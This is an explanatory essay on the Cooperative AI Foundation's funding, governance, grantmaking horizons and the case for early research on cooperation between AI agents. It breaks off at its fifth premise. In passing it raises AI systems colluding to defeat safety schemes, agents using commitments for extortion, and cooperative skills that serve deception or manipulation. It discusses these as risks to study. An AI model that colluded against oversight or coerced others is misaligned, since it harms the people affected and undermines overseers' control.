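# The Cooperative AI Foundation and the funding of long-term research on cooperation and conflict among AI systems

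## The foundation and the cooperation problems it studies

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a UK charity that funds research on how AI systems cooperate, bargain and come into conflict, with one another and with people. It began in 2021 with a $15 million pledge from a single philanthropic funder. It makes grants and runs a summer school, retreats for senior researchers, contests and a PhD fellowship. CAIF says on its website that its mission is to support research that raises the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI systems, roughly their skill at cooperating, in ways that benefit everyone. It gives priority to improvements that matter over the next 10 to 20 years or longer.

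People and firms are starting to give tasks to AI agents, systems that take actions for someone over many steps. Agents that work for different owners will interact, and the charity worries that the owners may all end up worse off than they needed to be, even if each agent serves its owner well.

### From a workshop paper to a charity

The foundation grew out of an academic paper, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020), which proposed that AI researchers treat cooperation as a field of its own. At the time, Allan Dafoe worked at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and all seven of his co-authors had posts at DeepMind, Google's AI company. They wrote the paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in December 2020.

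Dafoe and colleagues argued in part that the field had focused too heavily on pure conflict. Its most famous results in games with several players came from chess, go, two-player poker and StarCraft, where one side's gain is the other side's loss. An agent can master these games without learning anything about cooperation, because they offer no chance to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues checked for this focus in citation patterns. When machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) papers cited multi-agent work, around 10–15% of those citations were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers. They sorted the cited papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", which they call a rough proxy, so the numbers show little more than a general tilt toward conflict.

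A shorter version for a wider audience followed on 4 May 2021, when Dafoe and five others published the commentary "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground" in *Nature*. The new contributors included Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and government, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature about the need* (2021), the group argued that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, and so needs deliberate work. They also used the commentary to announce the foundation. On its page *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, GovAI, Dafoe's institute, credits the 2020 paper with leading to the $15 million. GovAI has reason to be generous about its own work, but the order of events is consistent with its claim.

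The money came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which described itself on the Cooperative AI Foundation's launch page as a Swiss nonprofit that enables research on improving the quality of life of future generations. According to the *Polaris Ventures* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the funder started in 2019 and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had about $200 million in assets. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures.

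Macroscopic's priorities help explain why it funds cooperative AI. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry lists three: existential risks from conflict, catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and the welfare of AI systems. The entry presents cooperative AI as a way to deal with conflict. So the funder came to cooperation largely through concern about severe failures of cooperation, a narrower and darker interest than the foundation's public language about shared benefit suggests.

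Macroscopic is still the Cooperative AI Foundation's main funder. The foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* lists a four-year commitment of $11.4 million from Macroscopic. At 2024 exchange rates, that year's $3.0 million instalment was equal to nearly all of the foundation's income for the year.

### Who governs it

The launch page listed five prospective trustees: Dafoe, Hadfield, Horvitz, Ruairi Donnelly and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. The Charity Commission's register page, *Trustees COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, gives 30 June 2021 as the appointment date for Dafoe, Hadfield and Horvitz.

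Most of the turnover came in 2025. Amodei resigned on 1 March. In mid-May Hadfield replaced Dafoe as chair, though Dafoe stayed on the board. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister, joined at the same time. On 6 June Donnelly left and Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic, joined. In October *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (Norman and Hammond, 2025) announced a sixth member. Graepel leads a team at Google DeepMind, worked on the go-playing system AlphaGo, and co-wrote both the 2020 paper and the *Nature* commentary.

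Half of the remaining board members work for companies that build AI. Dafoe and Graepel work at Google DeepMind, and Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Another member works for the main funder. Macroscopic also invested in Anthropic's Series A and Series B funding rounds, and Anthropic's chief executive sat on the foundation's board until 2025.

These ties matter because the trustees set the strategy and make the final decision on any grant above £50,000, after a committee that includes outside advisers has made a recommendation. In the 2024 accounts, the Cooperative AI Foundation reports no pay or expenses for trustees and no related-party transactions. This addresses whether trustees profit, but not whether a board with this make-up would be slower to fund research that embarrasses a large AI company. However, AI companies would have to use much of this research themselves,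 and they might not read the results if the charity had no contacts inside them. Both considerations seem real, and the accounts give an outsider little evidence for weighing them.

### Principals, mixed motives and cooperative intelligence

A *principal* is the person or organisation that an agent acts for. If a firm uses an AI agent to buy its components, the firm is the principal.

The outcome when two agents meet depends heavily on how far their principals' interests overlap. Dafoe and colleagues describe a spectrum from pure common interest, where anything that helps one party helps the others, to pure conflict, where any gain for one is a loss for the other. Everything in between is a *mixed-motive setting*, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash, so both cooperation and conflict are possible. Pure conflict is rare among simple two-player games. If each player has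 two options and ranks the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. This count doesn't show how often pure conflict occurs in real situations, but Dafoe and colleagues believe it is relatively rare there too.

*Cooperative intelligence* is harder to pin down. The working sense here is the skills an AI system, person or institution needs to achieve cooperation with others. Dafoe and colleagues group these under four headings and illustrate them with self-driving cars:

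- Understanding: a car predicts that a pedestrian looking at a phone hasn't noticed it.
- Communication: a car warns the vehicles behind it about debris on the road.
- Commitment: one driver makes room for another who wants to cross several lanes, but only if the other can be trusted to keep moving.
- Institutions: a city sets a congestion charge that leaves drivers as a group better off.

The foundation's wording varies. In its accounts, it refers to "methods for achieving or enhancing cooperation", while on its website it refers to skills and adds that the concept still needs research. In a personal post, *Cooperative AI three things that confused me as a beginner*, a staff member defines the concept as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and with many kinds of other agents.

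An agent that reads its opponents perfectly, makes believable commitments and uses both skills for extortion has plenty of cooperative intelligence if the term means a set of skills, but little if the definition includes promoting social welfare. The staff member acknowledges that the skills on the list sounded dangerous at first reading, since deception and manipulation draw on the same ones, and that people in the field had not agreed on a single definition of cooperative intelligence.

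### A worked Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two rival manufacturers, A and B, each use an AI agent to buy the same scarce component. Each agent can either order what its firm needs or hoard by ordering far more, both to be safe and to leave the rival short. The agents choose at the same time and only once. The table gives each firm's profit in millions, with A's first.

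| | B's agent orders what B needs | B's agent hoards |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent orders what A needs** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A's agent hoards** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B's agent shows restraint, hoarding earns A 5 instead of 3. If B's agent hoards, hoarding earns A 1 instead of 0. Hoarding is therefore better for A whatever B's agent does, and the same is true for B. Both agents hoard, so each firm earns 1, when each would have earned 3 if both agents had shown restraint.

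Each agent did what its principal would have told it to do, given the choice it faced, so neither has malfunctioned. A cleverer or more loyal agent would still hoard. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

Talking doesn't help much by itself, because an agent that promises restraint and then hoards earns its firm 5. Solutions change something about the game. For example, if A's agent can bind itself to show restraint if and only if B's agent does, then B's agent gets 3 for restraint and 1 for hoarding, so it will choose restraint. The hard part is making the promise binding and getting the other side to believe it.

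Repetition can also sustain restraint. Say the firms order every month, with no known last month, and each values next month's profit at a fraction *d* of this month's. Each agent shows restraint until the other hoards, then hoards forever. Keeping to this arrangement is worth 3/(1 − *d*) to a firm. Breaking it is worth 5 now and 1 in every later month, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*) in total. Keeping to it is at least as good when *d* is one half or more. Restraint can therefore last if the firms expect to go on trading, but it may fail if they panic about this month's supply.

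An institution could achieve the same result more bluntly. If the supplier fines hoarders more than 2 million, a firm does better by ordering only what it needs, whatever its rival does.

Real purchasing is rarely as bleak as the one-shot game, because firms have contracts, reputations and lawyers. Some mixed-motive games also differ from the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. Commitment helps if only one driver commits to driving straight, because the other's best reply is to swerve. If both commit, they crash. An ability that helps the parties in one game can harm them in another, which is a reason to study more than one.

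### Three different problems in the same purchase

The two purchasing agents also help to separate three problems that are easy to run together.

Alignment is the problem of getting an agent to do what its principal intends. Suppose Firm A tells its agent to cut costs, and the agent saves money by buying parts that fail within a month. This failure involves only Firm A and its agent. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem because the principal's wishes have priority over the agent's.

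Another is cooperation between agents with different principals, which they call the "horizontal" problem. Here each agent is perfectly aligned with its own firm, but each firm still loses 2 million by hoarding. No one's wishes automatically take priority, so the work is about bargaining, trust, credible communication and commitment.

The last is cooperation between the people who build AI. Two companies that sell these purchasing agents might each want three more months of testing but fear that the other will launch first. The payoffs may match those in the table above, but the players are now companies, and the remedies are agreements between them or government rules.

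The foundation funds research on agents with different principals. In *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, its June 2026 announcement of a joint research fund, it argued that attending only to the safety and alignment of individual models is insufficient once many actors deploy agents on shared infrastructure. Its remit also includes AI that helps people cooperate, according to *What is Cooperative AI?*, part of its online course. Translation tools are a simple example. A tool of that kind might one day help the two sellers agree on a testing period, but funding the research is different from brokering such an agreement.

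As long as customers choose their agents, the horizontal problem of cooperation will remain even if the vertical problem of alignment is solved. The dilemma would vanish if engineers aligned every agent with the good of everyone affected. If each purchasing agent cared about the two firms' total profit, mutual restraint would be worth 6 to both agents, one-sided hoarding 5 and mutual hoarding 2, so restraint would be the better choice whatever the other agent did. But the Cooperative AI Foundation points out in its course unit *Cooperative Agents* that most people and companies would prefer an assistant that negotiates good deals for them and protects their interests, so the agents that meet in the market will mostly be partisan.

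More cooperation isn't always better. If the two purchasing agents both bid low and split the savings, they are cooperating on behalf of different principals, but they are also forming a buyers' cartel at the supplier's expense. A commenter on the staff member's post worried that more cooperative AI systems might collude to defeat a safety scheme that would otherwise have worked. The staff member agreed, and said the priorities of the foundation's grant call at the time included methods for detecting and preventing collusion between AI models.

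## What long-term means in the foundation's grantmaking

Suppose the foundation pays a researcher to study how two purchasing agents could make binding promises to each other. "Long-term" could describe any of four periods:

- Length of the grant: how long the money supports the work.
- Time to publication: how long before other people can read the results.
- Time to use: how long before someone builds, deploys or regulates AI systems differently because of the results. Counted from the award, this is the grant's *payoff horizon*.
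- Target date: when the AI systems that the research is about will exist.

The foundation's grants are short. *Research Grants 2025*, the rules for that year's call, limited projects to two years, or 12 months on the early-career track. Applications closed in January 2025 and projects had to begin within a year, so all of them should end by January 2028. The joint fund of June 2026 also pays for one to two years. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic partner that runs the call, usually pays in one-year instalments and reviews progress before renewing. A researcher who wanted a decade of support would need to win several grants in a row.

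### A theory laboratory and a scoping study

One of the foundation's first grants helped set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University, led by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. The grant was $500,000 for 2021 to 2025 (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024), a longer period than the foundation's later rules would allow. FOCAL works on the decision theory and game theory that advanced agents would need to cooperate, and on how to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems. The grant summary gives no date for the arrival of such agents.

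The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the full text of the 2026 joint call, lists a 2023 paper by Conitzer and Oesterheld among the earlier work behind the call. So some of what Conitzer wrote during the grant had reached a research agenda within five years, although one of the funders who wrote that agenda had also paid for his laboratory, FOCAL. The citation doesn't show whether any company has built an agent differently because of FOCAL.

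The other grant, to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), was much smaller. It provided 373,000 Swedish kronor (less than $40,000) for a 2025 scoping study on the risks that interacting agents may pose to international peace and security. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025), SIPRI was to raise awareness among diplomats and gather what it would need to design a possible larger project on governing such agents.

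The grant was short, and an essay by Vincent Boulanin and two colleagues at SIPRI came out within the grant year. SIPRI followed it with a public webinar on 15 October. The essay is about agents that could already manage calendars, book flights and carry out literature reviews, and in it Boulanin and his colleagues call on policymakers to respond "in short order".

Boulanin and colleagues want neutral test environments where agents from rival companies can meet, and shared norms for how agents behave towards one another. Companies and governments would have to agree on both, so putting the research to use could still easily take years. Boulanin has since spoken about agentic AI on a panel connected with REAIM, a series of international summits on military AI, but SIPRI doesn't link that appearance to the grant.

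### The 10-to-20-year statement

On its 2021 launch page, the Cooperative AI Foundation described its mission without giving a time horizon in years. The closest thing to one was its funder's interest in future generations.

The 10-to-20-year wording probably goes back to the Cooperative AI Foundation's first year or so. It appears in an early, undated version of the foundation's mission text, which cites the *Nature* commentary and so can't be older than May 2021. That version lacks the current page's passage on *differential progress*, which means advancing abilities that reliably help cooperation faster than abilities that also serve deception or coercion. The passage mentions a "recent" seminar, held on 10 March 2022 according to the foundation's home page. It was therefore probably added soon after that date, and the early version is probably older.

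On its current page, the Cooperative AI Foundation uses a span of 10 to 20 years to describe both when it wants to see improvements and which systems count as advanced AI. It gives priority to improvements "over the next 10-20 years (or longer)" that would have been unlikely without its support. It defines advanced AI as today's best systems plus the powerful systems it expects in the next 10 to 20 years, together with the people and organisations around them. Because the definition includes present systems, a project on the agents of 2026 counts as work on advanced AI. The early version referred to systems expected "in 10-20 years", without "the next", which sounds more distant.

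Neither version has a starting year, so a reader can't tell which years the foundation means. Counted from 2022, the span runs from 2032 to 2042. If it moves with the calendar, it now runs from 2036 to 2046.

Taken literally, the 20-year span also makes the test harder for a grant to meet. If a grant only brought a result forward by three years, someone else would probably have found it within the 20 years, so it wouldn't have been "unlikely" without the foundation's support. The Cooperative AI Foundation used a less strict test in its 2025 call, where it aimed to avoid funding work that was likely to happen "(soon)" anyway.

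The mission page lists the joint fund that closed in August 2026 among past calls, so both statements were still on the page after that month. I would be cautious about treating their presence as a reaffirmation.

The same page describes the foundation as "new" five years after its launch, and has Latin filler text under its headings for competitions and grants. The statements may still be there because nobody has revised the page.

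Later documents refer to years without saying how many. In its strategy for 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) expected its approach to "evolve quite quickly" as AI changed. It planned to try a broad range of activities, then make bolder bets on the promising ones. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, wrote that the foundation's interventions typically take years to produce measurable impact, and that many of its research projects hadn't finished. In the 2024 accounts, which the trustees approved in July 2025, they also said that most effects would take years, so the foundation reported mainly on how well it had carried out its activities. These remarks concern the time to use, and are consistent with either three years or fifteen.

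### "Much shorter timelines"

The clearest revision to the expected timeline appears in the Cooperative AI Foundation's job advertisement *Chief Executive Officer* (2026). The foundation wrote that AI had progressed rapidly since 2021, with "much shorter timelines" to the integration of advanced agents into society than people had expected.

In AI, *timelines* usually means forecasts of when systems will reach some level of capability, but the advertisement is about the spread of agents through society. Firms can deploy agents everywhere before any system surpasses people at most tasks, so the foundation could have written that sentence without changing its view of when superhuman AI will arrive. It gave no dates for either the old expectation or the new one.

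In the advertisement, the foundation brings the target date closer, at least for societies full of interacting agents, but does not claim that research will produce results faster. "The next five years" refers to the period over which the chief executive would shape the organisation, and a chief executive could use that time to fund work meant for 2040. The foundation added that its activities, its research priorities and even its basic understanding of cooperative AI "may need to evolve". This is a big concession for a charity built around that concept, though it commits nobody to a particular change, and advertisements for chief executives tend to promise a new phase.

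The joint fund announced in June fits the nearer target date. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners said that ecosystems of agents with different owners were beginning to emerge. They still asked for foundational science, but their priorities include work that engineers could apply fairly soon, such as stress-testing the protocols that agents use for identity, reputation and commitment, and finding ways to monitor agents already in use.

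*CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced on 8 September that Brigit Goebelbecker would become chief executive in October 2026. Goebelbecker came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. She had worked on its strategy and delivery for two years while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. A managing director and a research director had previously led the foundation jointly. The change brings in experience of running a fast-growing organisation, while Lewis Hammond continues to lead the science as research director. Gillian Hadfield, who chairs the board, said that the need for cooperative AI had become increasingly urgent and that the foundation should "accelerate and scale its efforts".

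The foundation doesn't appear to have published a new strategy yet. According to the 2024 accounts, the trustees planned to meet in person during 2025 to shape one. The foundation's list of blog posts, whose latest entry is from 9 September 2026, includes no strategy after the one for 2024. Candidates for chief executive had to present a vision to the trustees, so the board has presumably seen an outline it likes and may have left the details to the new chief executive. So far, the 10-to-20-year span is the only numerical horizon for research that the foundation has published.

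### Relevance to systems that do not yet exist

A nearer target date makes prediction easier, but a grantmaker must still judge which of today's results will hold for systems that nobody has built. In the guidance for its 2025 call, the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged that it can't know this for sure, and gave two signs that a project is less likely to stay relevant. One is heavy dependence on features of current systems that the foundation expects later generations to lose. The other is theory with assumptions so restrictive that it's unlikely to generalise to real advanced AI. A researcher who avoids the first problem by ignoring the details of current models can easily run into the second.

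Two grants that the foundation awarded before publishing this guidance show how it might work. Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine received $450,000 for 2023 to 2025 to study cooperation and negotiation in large language models. The foundation described a planned benchmark in which models converse with people while researchers measure skills such as negotiation, deception and modelling other agents.

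If the benchmark showed a 2023 model giving in whenever the other side claimed to have a better offer, that finding would be a poor fit for the guidance. The weakness may come from how one company trained one model, and the next model may not have it. The benchmark could stay useful for longer, because people will probably still bargain with AI systems in ordinary language, and researchers can repeat the same conversations with each new model. It would lose its value if every new model scored near the top. The guidance therefore gives researchers a reason to build tests that others can reuse, and to treat the scores of current models as a by-product.

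Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes at Harvard, for example, received $140,000 in 2024 for theoretical work on *Stackelberg equilibria*, which arise when one party, the leader, commits to a strategy and the others choose their best response. They aimed to develop ways for agents to learn such equilibria during training, and to use them to promote cooperation. In the simplest textbook version, the followers know the leader's strategy and are certain that the leader will keep to it. This assumption looks restrictive, because agents from rival firms may well doubt each other.

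We can check this with the conditional promise in the purchasing game. Suppose B's agent thinks that the promise by A's agent to match its choice is binding with probability *p*. If the promise isn't binding, A's agent will hoard whatever B's agent does. Restraint therefore earns B's firm 3 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, an average of 3*p*. Hoarding earns it 1 either way. B's agent does better by showing restraint whenever *p* is above one third, so in this game the promise can work even if B's agent seriously doubts it.

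The assumption of a single leader is harder to relax. Two agents can make incompatible commitments, as in Chicken, and nothing determines which of two rival firms' agents gets to lead. But Gerstgrasser and Parkes also considered cases in which the leader is the designer of the game. An online marketplace that sets rules for the agents trading on it is in roughly that position, and probably still will be when the agents are more capable. The theory could therefore be a reasonable long-term bet for marketplaces even if it is a poor one for rival agents, so a reviewer would have to ask where its assumptions are likely to hold before marking it down.

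## The argument for funding cooperation research early

The foundation doesn't appear to have published its case for funding this research early as a single argument. Its documents, and the research agendas that shaped the field, supply five premises:

1. Advanced AI systems with different principals will interact in high-stakes settings.
2. Systems that are safe alone can cause serious harm together.
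3. Companies and ordinary academic funding won't supply enough of the research needed to prevent that harm.
4. Researchers can do some of this work before the systems exist, and the results will carry over.
5. Funders can steer the work so that it helps cooperation more than coercion.

If all five premises hold, a charity that funds this research early can do good that nobody else would do. In its 2024 strategy, the Cooperative AI Foundation states premise 2 almost word for word and comes close to premise 1. It describes an emerging global ecosystem of AI tools inside critical human systems, with agents increasingly acting in the real world, and says that universities, companies and governments pay limited attention to cooperative AI. The claim about limited attention describes 2024, so the prediction in premise 3 is a reconstruction. Premise 4 is also a reconstruction, because a horizon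 of 10 to 20 years makes sense only if it is true. The foundation's mission page states an aim, and premise 5 adds the claim that this aim is achievable.

If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and the premises are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 33%. A grant can still be worth making if the harm it might prevent is large enough.

Much of the reasoning is older than the foundation. In January 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies worst-case outcomes from AI, published *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda by Jesse Clifton (2020), who is now one of the foundation's trustees. That November Andrew Critch (2020), a researcher at Berkeley, posted *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. The post scored ten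 fields by how helpful work in them might be for preventing human extinction or something comparably bad. Several alignment researchers on the forum disputed the ranking.

### Premise 1: different principals, high stakes

Clifton's agenda is about *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton mainly worries that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as the parties become more capable. If two purchasing agents fail to reach a deal, their firms lose a few million, but two systems that run armies or power grids could do far more damage. Clifton also counts people who use narrow but powerful AI tools among the parties, so the premise doesn't depend on fully autonomous agents.

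The argument would fail if one company, state or coalition pulled so far ahead that nobody else's systems mattered. Clifton takes this possibility seriously, and rapid jumps in AI capability might make it more likely. At first sight, a single dominant actor even seems preferable, because it would have nobody left to fight.

In a comment under Critch's post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that the kind of research that will be useful depends on the returns to investment in AI. If each extra dollar buys more capability than the last, one project may end up far ahead, and whoever controls its system will have all the power. The useful research would then concern who can use that system and how to combine many people's wishes into its instructions. If returns rise less steeply, there will be many powerful systems, and their ability to coordinate with each other will matter. So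 a dominant system would leave some cooperation research useful, but not much of the work on bargaining between rivals.

One good reply, from Clifton, is that dominance lowers the risk of conflict only after someone has achieved it, and the contest beforehand could be the dangerous part. Another is that a dominant developer isn't the same as a dominant principal. One company could supply every purchasing agent in the world, and Firm A's agent would still be buying for Firm A. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, expect something like this, with different people using copies or near-copies of the same software agent to act for them. The premise fails only if power over the systems becomes concentrated, and concentration among the companies that build them isn't enough.

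### Premise 2: systems that are safe alone

In the "flash crash" of 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9% in a very short time. Conitzer and Oesterheld use it as their example of algorithms interacting disastrously, since high-frequency trading programs played a major role. They also illustrate the point more precisely with a thought experiment.

Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7. The quality of the service is the lower of the two levels. Humanity and both agents want it to be high, but each agent also gets a small bonus of 4 points if its own level is the lower one, or 2 points if the levels are equal.

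If both choose 7, each scores 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 scores 6 + 4 = 10. Once both are at 6, each scores 8 and can get 9 by dropping to 5. Each agent can keep gaining this way until both reach 0, where each scores 2 and an agent that raised its level alone would score 0. The only equilibrium is therefore the worst possible service, even though neither agent's score is ever more than 4 points away from humanity's. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that, with enough quality levels, this result holds even when the agents are as close to perfectly aligned as anyone likes. The same numbers also apply to two agents that are each perfectly aligned with a different group of people, if the groups' aims differ slightly.

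One reasonable objection is that two clever agents would see the trap and agree to stay at 7. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a broader version of this point in a comment on Critch's post. He argued that once AI systems do what their users want, firms and governments can use them much as they use staff, and systems that represent individuals can deal with each other through markets and democracies. He asked which risks would then remain for technical research to address.

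Critch argued that giving everyone a more powerful agent doesn't necessarily make society healthier, and might hasten its destruction. He wanted developers to build systems that fit into society from the start, by being transparent and visibly fair to people other than their users. This is a reasonable political judgement, but it doesn't explain why capable agents would fail to make a deal that suits them all.

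Clifton offers a better explanation, taken from research on war. In a classic article, the political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why rational parties might fight even though both lose something by fighting: they can't trust each other to keep a settlement, they have private information and reasons to lie about it, or they can't divide what they are fighting over. Clifton plays down the last reason with an example. Suppose two countries want a territory worth 100 to each, the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting. If they fight, they can expect 40 and 20. Both do better if they let a random draw with the same odds decide, because they can then expect 60 and 40.

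The draw works only if both countries believe the 60% figure and the loser then hands over the territory. More intelligence might help with both conditions, for example if AI systems could inspect one another. But timing can still prevent a deal. Clifton describes *commitment races*, in which each side hurries to commit to a demand before the other does, like a driver in Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Openness may expose a dangerous commitment before it is complete, but it also makes the commitment more effective, because throwing out the wheel works only if the other driver sees it.

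Agents can also fail to reach a deal even when neither intends to threaten the other. Suppose two firms can save 10 million by sharing a shipping contract, and one of them ships 70% of the goods. Its agent insists on 7 million, a share proportional to volume. The other agent insists on an equal split, which would give it 5 million. Both rules are reasonable, but together they require 12 million. If the firms have already fixed these rules in their agents, the agents will not reach a deal, however well they reason about everything else.

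Reputation is of limited help in sustaining cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe earlier experiments by Moon and Conitzer that modelled players on a social network who could hear about each other's betrayals. As conditions changed gradually, the group able to sustain cooperation shrank suddenly from all the players to none.

These arguments show that capable and aligned systems could do serious harm together. The likelihood depends largely on whether people and their agents make binding commitments before they are good at avoiding bad ones, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that. The foundation's first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), is about this topic.

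### Premise 3: what others will pay for anyway

Companies that sell AI purchasing agents will pay for a lot of research on negotiation and on predicting other agents, because customers won't keep an agent that loses deals by negotiating badly or gets cheated. If this research covers most of what the world needs, a charity adds little by funding more.

Critch's ranking gives this objection some support. He scored each field out of ten on how much contributions to it would help with extinction-level risks, and on how neglected it was or would become. The scores date from 2020 and he called them "entirely subjective", but they show where an informed researcher expected charity to be needed. The table lists six of his ten fields.

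| Field | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning (teaching AI what people want) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent foundations (theory of how agents decide) | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability (making an AI system's reasoning understandable) | 8 | 6 | 2 |
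| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 7 | 5 |

These scores are awkward for the foundation. The field that sounds most like cooperative AI is multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents by reward in a shared environment. Critch gave it 2 for helpfulness because he thought it would mostly help companies deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines that might endanger people. He also expected that it would not be neglected at all by 2030. He made a partial exception for work that gets separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive environments, since it might prevent destructive conflicts between fleets, but he warned that even this work could help machines cooperate in ways that exclude people.

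Research on how groups of people can make decisions about AI and hold its makers to account ranks much higher. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch made a similar division between the safety problems he expected industry to solve and those he expected it to leave alone.

The best defence of the premise is that firms can't collect all the benefits of cooperation research. A firm can charge for an agent that buys cheaply, but it can't easily charge for a neutral test in which rival agents meet, or for a commitment protocol that works only if its competitors use it too. Firms also have less reason to prevent harm to outsiders. If the two purchasing agents hoard so much of a component that a hospital can't repair its scanners, neither firm pays for that, and a court would struggle to decide which one caused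 it. Critch expected research on AI side effects to stay somewhat neglected because harm is easier to punish in court when one party is responsible.

Universities have different incentives, but those don't guarantee that this work gets done either. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes on its mission page that several research groups may knowingly race to solve the same problem. Funding one of them might produce a prestigious paper without changing what the world knows a few years later.

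The evidence that the field as a whole is neglected is thin. In its 2024 strategy, the foundation refers to "only a tiny fraction" of the world's AI research capacity but gives no figure. Since then, Google DeepMind has joined the foundation in the $10 million fund of June 2026. A sceptic could say this shows that companies will pay for the research, while the foundation could say it attracted money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Either way, premise 3 looks true of research on shared tests, protocols and harm to outsiders, but doubtful for anything that makes one customer's agent better at its job.

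### Premise 4: what carries over

When Dafoe and colleagues wrote the field's founding paper in 2020, many experiments on cooperation used agents that learned by trial and error in small games. A language model is first trained on a huge amount of human writing, including textbook accounts of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a finding about when trial-and-error learners start hoarding may barely apply to it.

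In Conitzer and Oesterheld's quality example, 0 is the only equilibrium. This follows from the payoffs, so it is true whatever kind of agent plays. They also say that typical learning algorithms which consider only the agent's own payoff would end up at 0. This second claim might not last, because it is about methods such as *Q-learning*, in which an agent estimates the value of each action from experience. A language model might stay at 7 out of habits it picked up from people, or it might reason its way down faster than any learning algorithm.

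The argument for funding this research early isn't a reason to fund only theory, since a theorem can go unused for decades. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe agents that can read each other's source code, which makes new kinds of cooperation possible. But the usual analysis treats the people who submit the programs as the rational players, so it doesn't explain how an agent should learn or reason for itself. They also say that the philosophical literature on decision-making gives little guidance on how to build agents that follow its theories. Clifton's open questions include whether theoretical research will translate into the governance of AI.

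Some features of AI agents seem likely to persist even as training methods change. Owners can copy software exactly and may let others inspect it. Clifton expects machine intelligence to change how well agents can make credible commitments, modify themselves or create successors, and model one another. Ordinary game theory has mostly dealt with people and states, so it offers less guidance about such agents. Researchers can start studying how these abilities affect cooperation before anyone knows which kind of system will have them.

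Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, looked at risks over the next century, a much longer period than the foundation's horizon. Sammy Martin, commenting on Critch's post, quoted their suggestion that multi-agent researchers keep returning to the same social dilemmas with whatever kind of AI is leading in a given year, and classify the behaviour they find. Much of the objection still applies to this approach, because the old results don't carry over, but the tests and the people who know how to run them do, as with a reusable negotiation benchmark.

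Two other arguments for starting early depend less on old results staying true. The first is from Dafoe and colleagues, who say that "earlier is better" in cooperation research, other things being equal. Cooperation relies on shared vocabularies, norms and protocols that are hard to change once many people use them. If the first widely used protocol for purchasing agents has no way to express a conditional promise, later agents may inherit the gap even if they are capable of making one. Dafoe and colleagues want today's systems to be compatible with future advances in cooperation. Clifton similarly asks whether engineers must make certain choices early on for AI systems to be able to inspect one another later.

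The other argument, from Critch, concerns *governance demands*, his term for social and political pressure for AI to have or avoid certain effects. Suppose a government wants firms to show that their agents don't form cartels. If a reliable test is ten years of research away, companies can say that the demand is impossible to meet. That claim is harder to make if the test is a year away, and harder still if it already exists. Critch called this kind of research the most important work a computer scientist could do for existential safety, and he urged researchers to anticipate demands that would arise over the next 10 to 30 years. For this purpose, early research needs to show that a demand can be met, but it doesn't have to produce the version that companies eventually use.

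Daniel Filan, another commenter, objected that many demands for regulation are unjust or useless. He pointed out that regulators are often too lenient with established companies and too strict with newcomers. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands. A funder who accepts Critch's argument therefore has to make political as well as scientific judgments years in advance.

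### Premise 5: promises and threats

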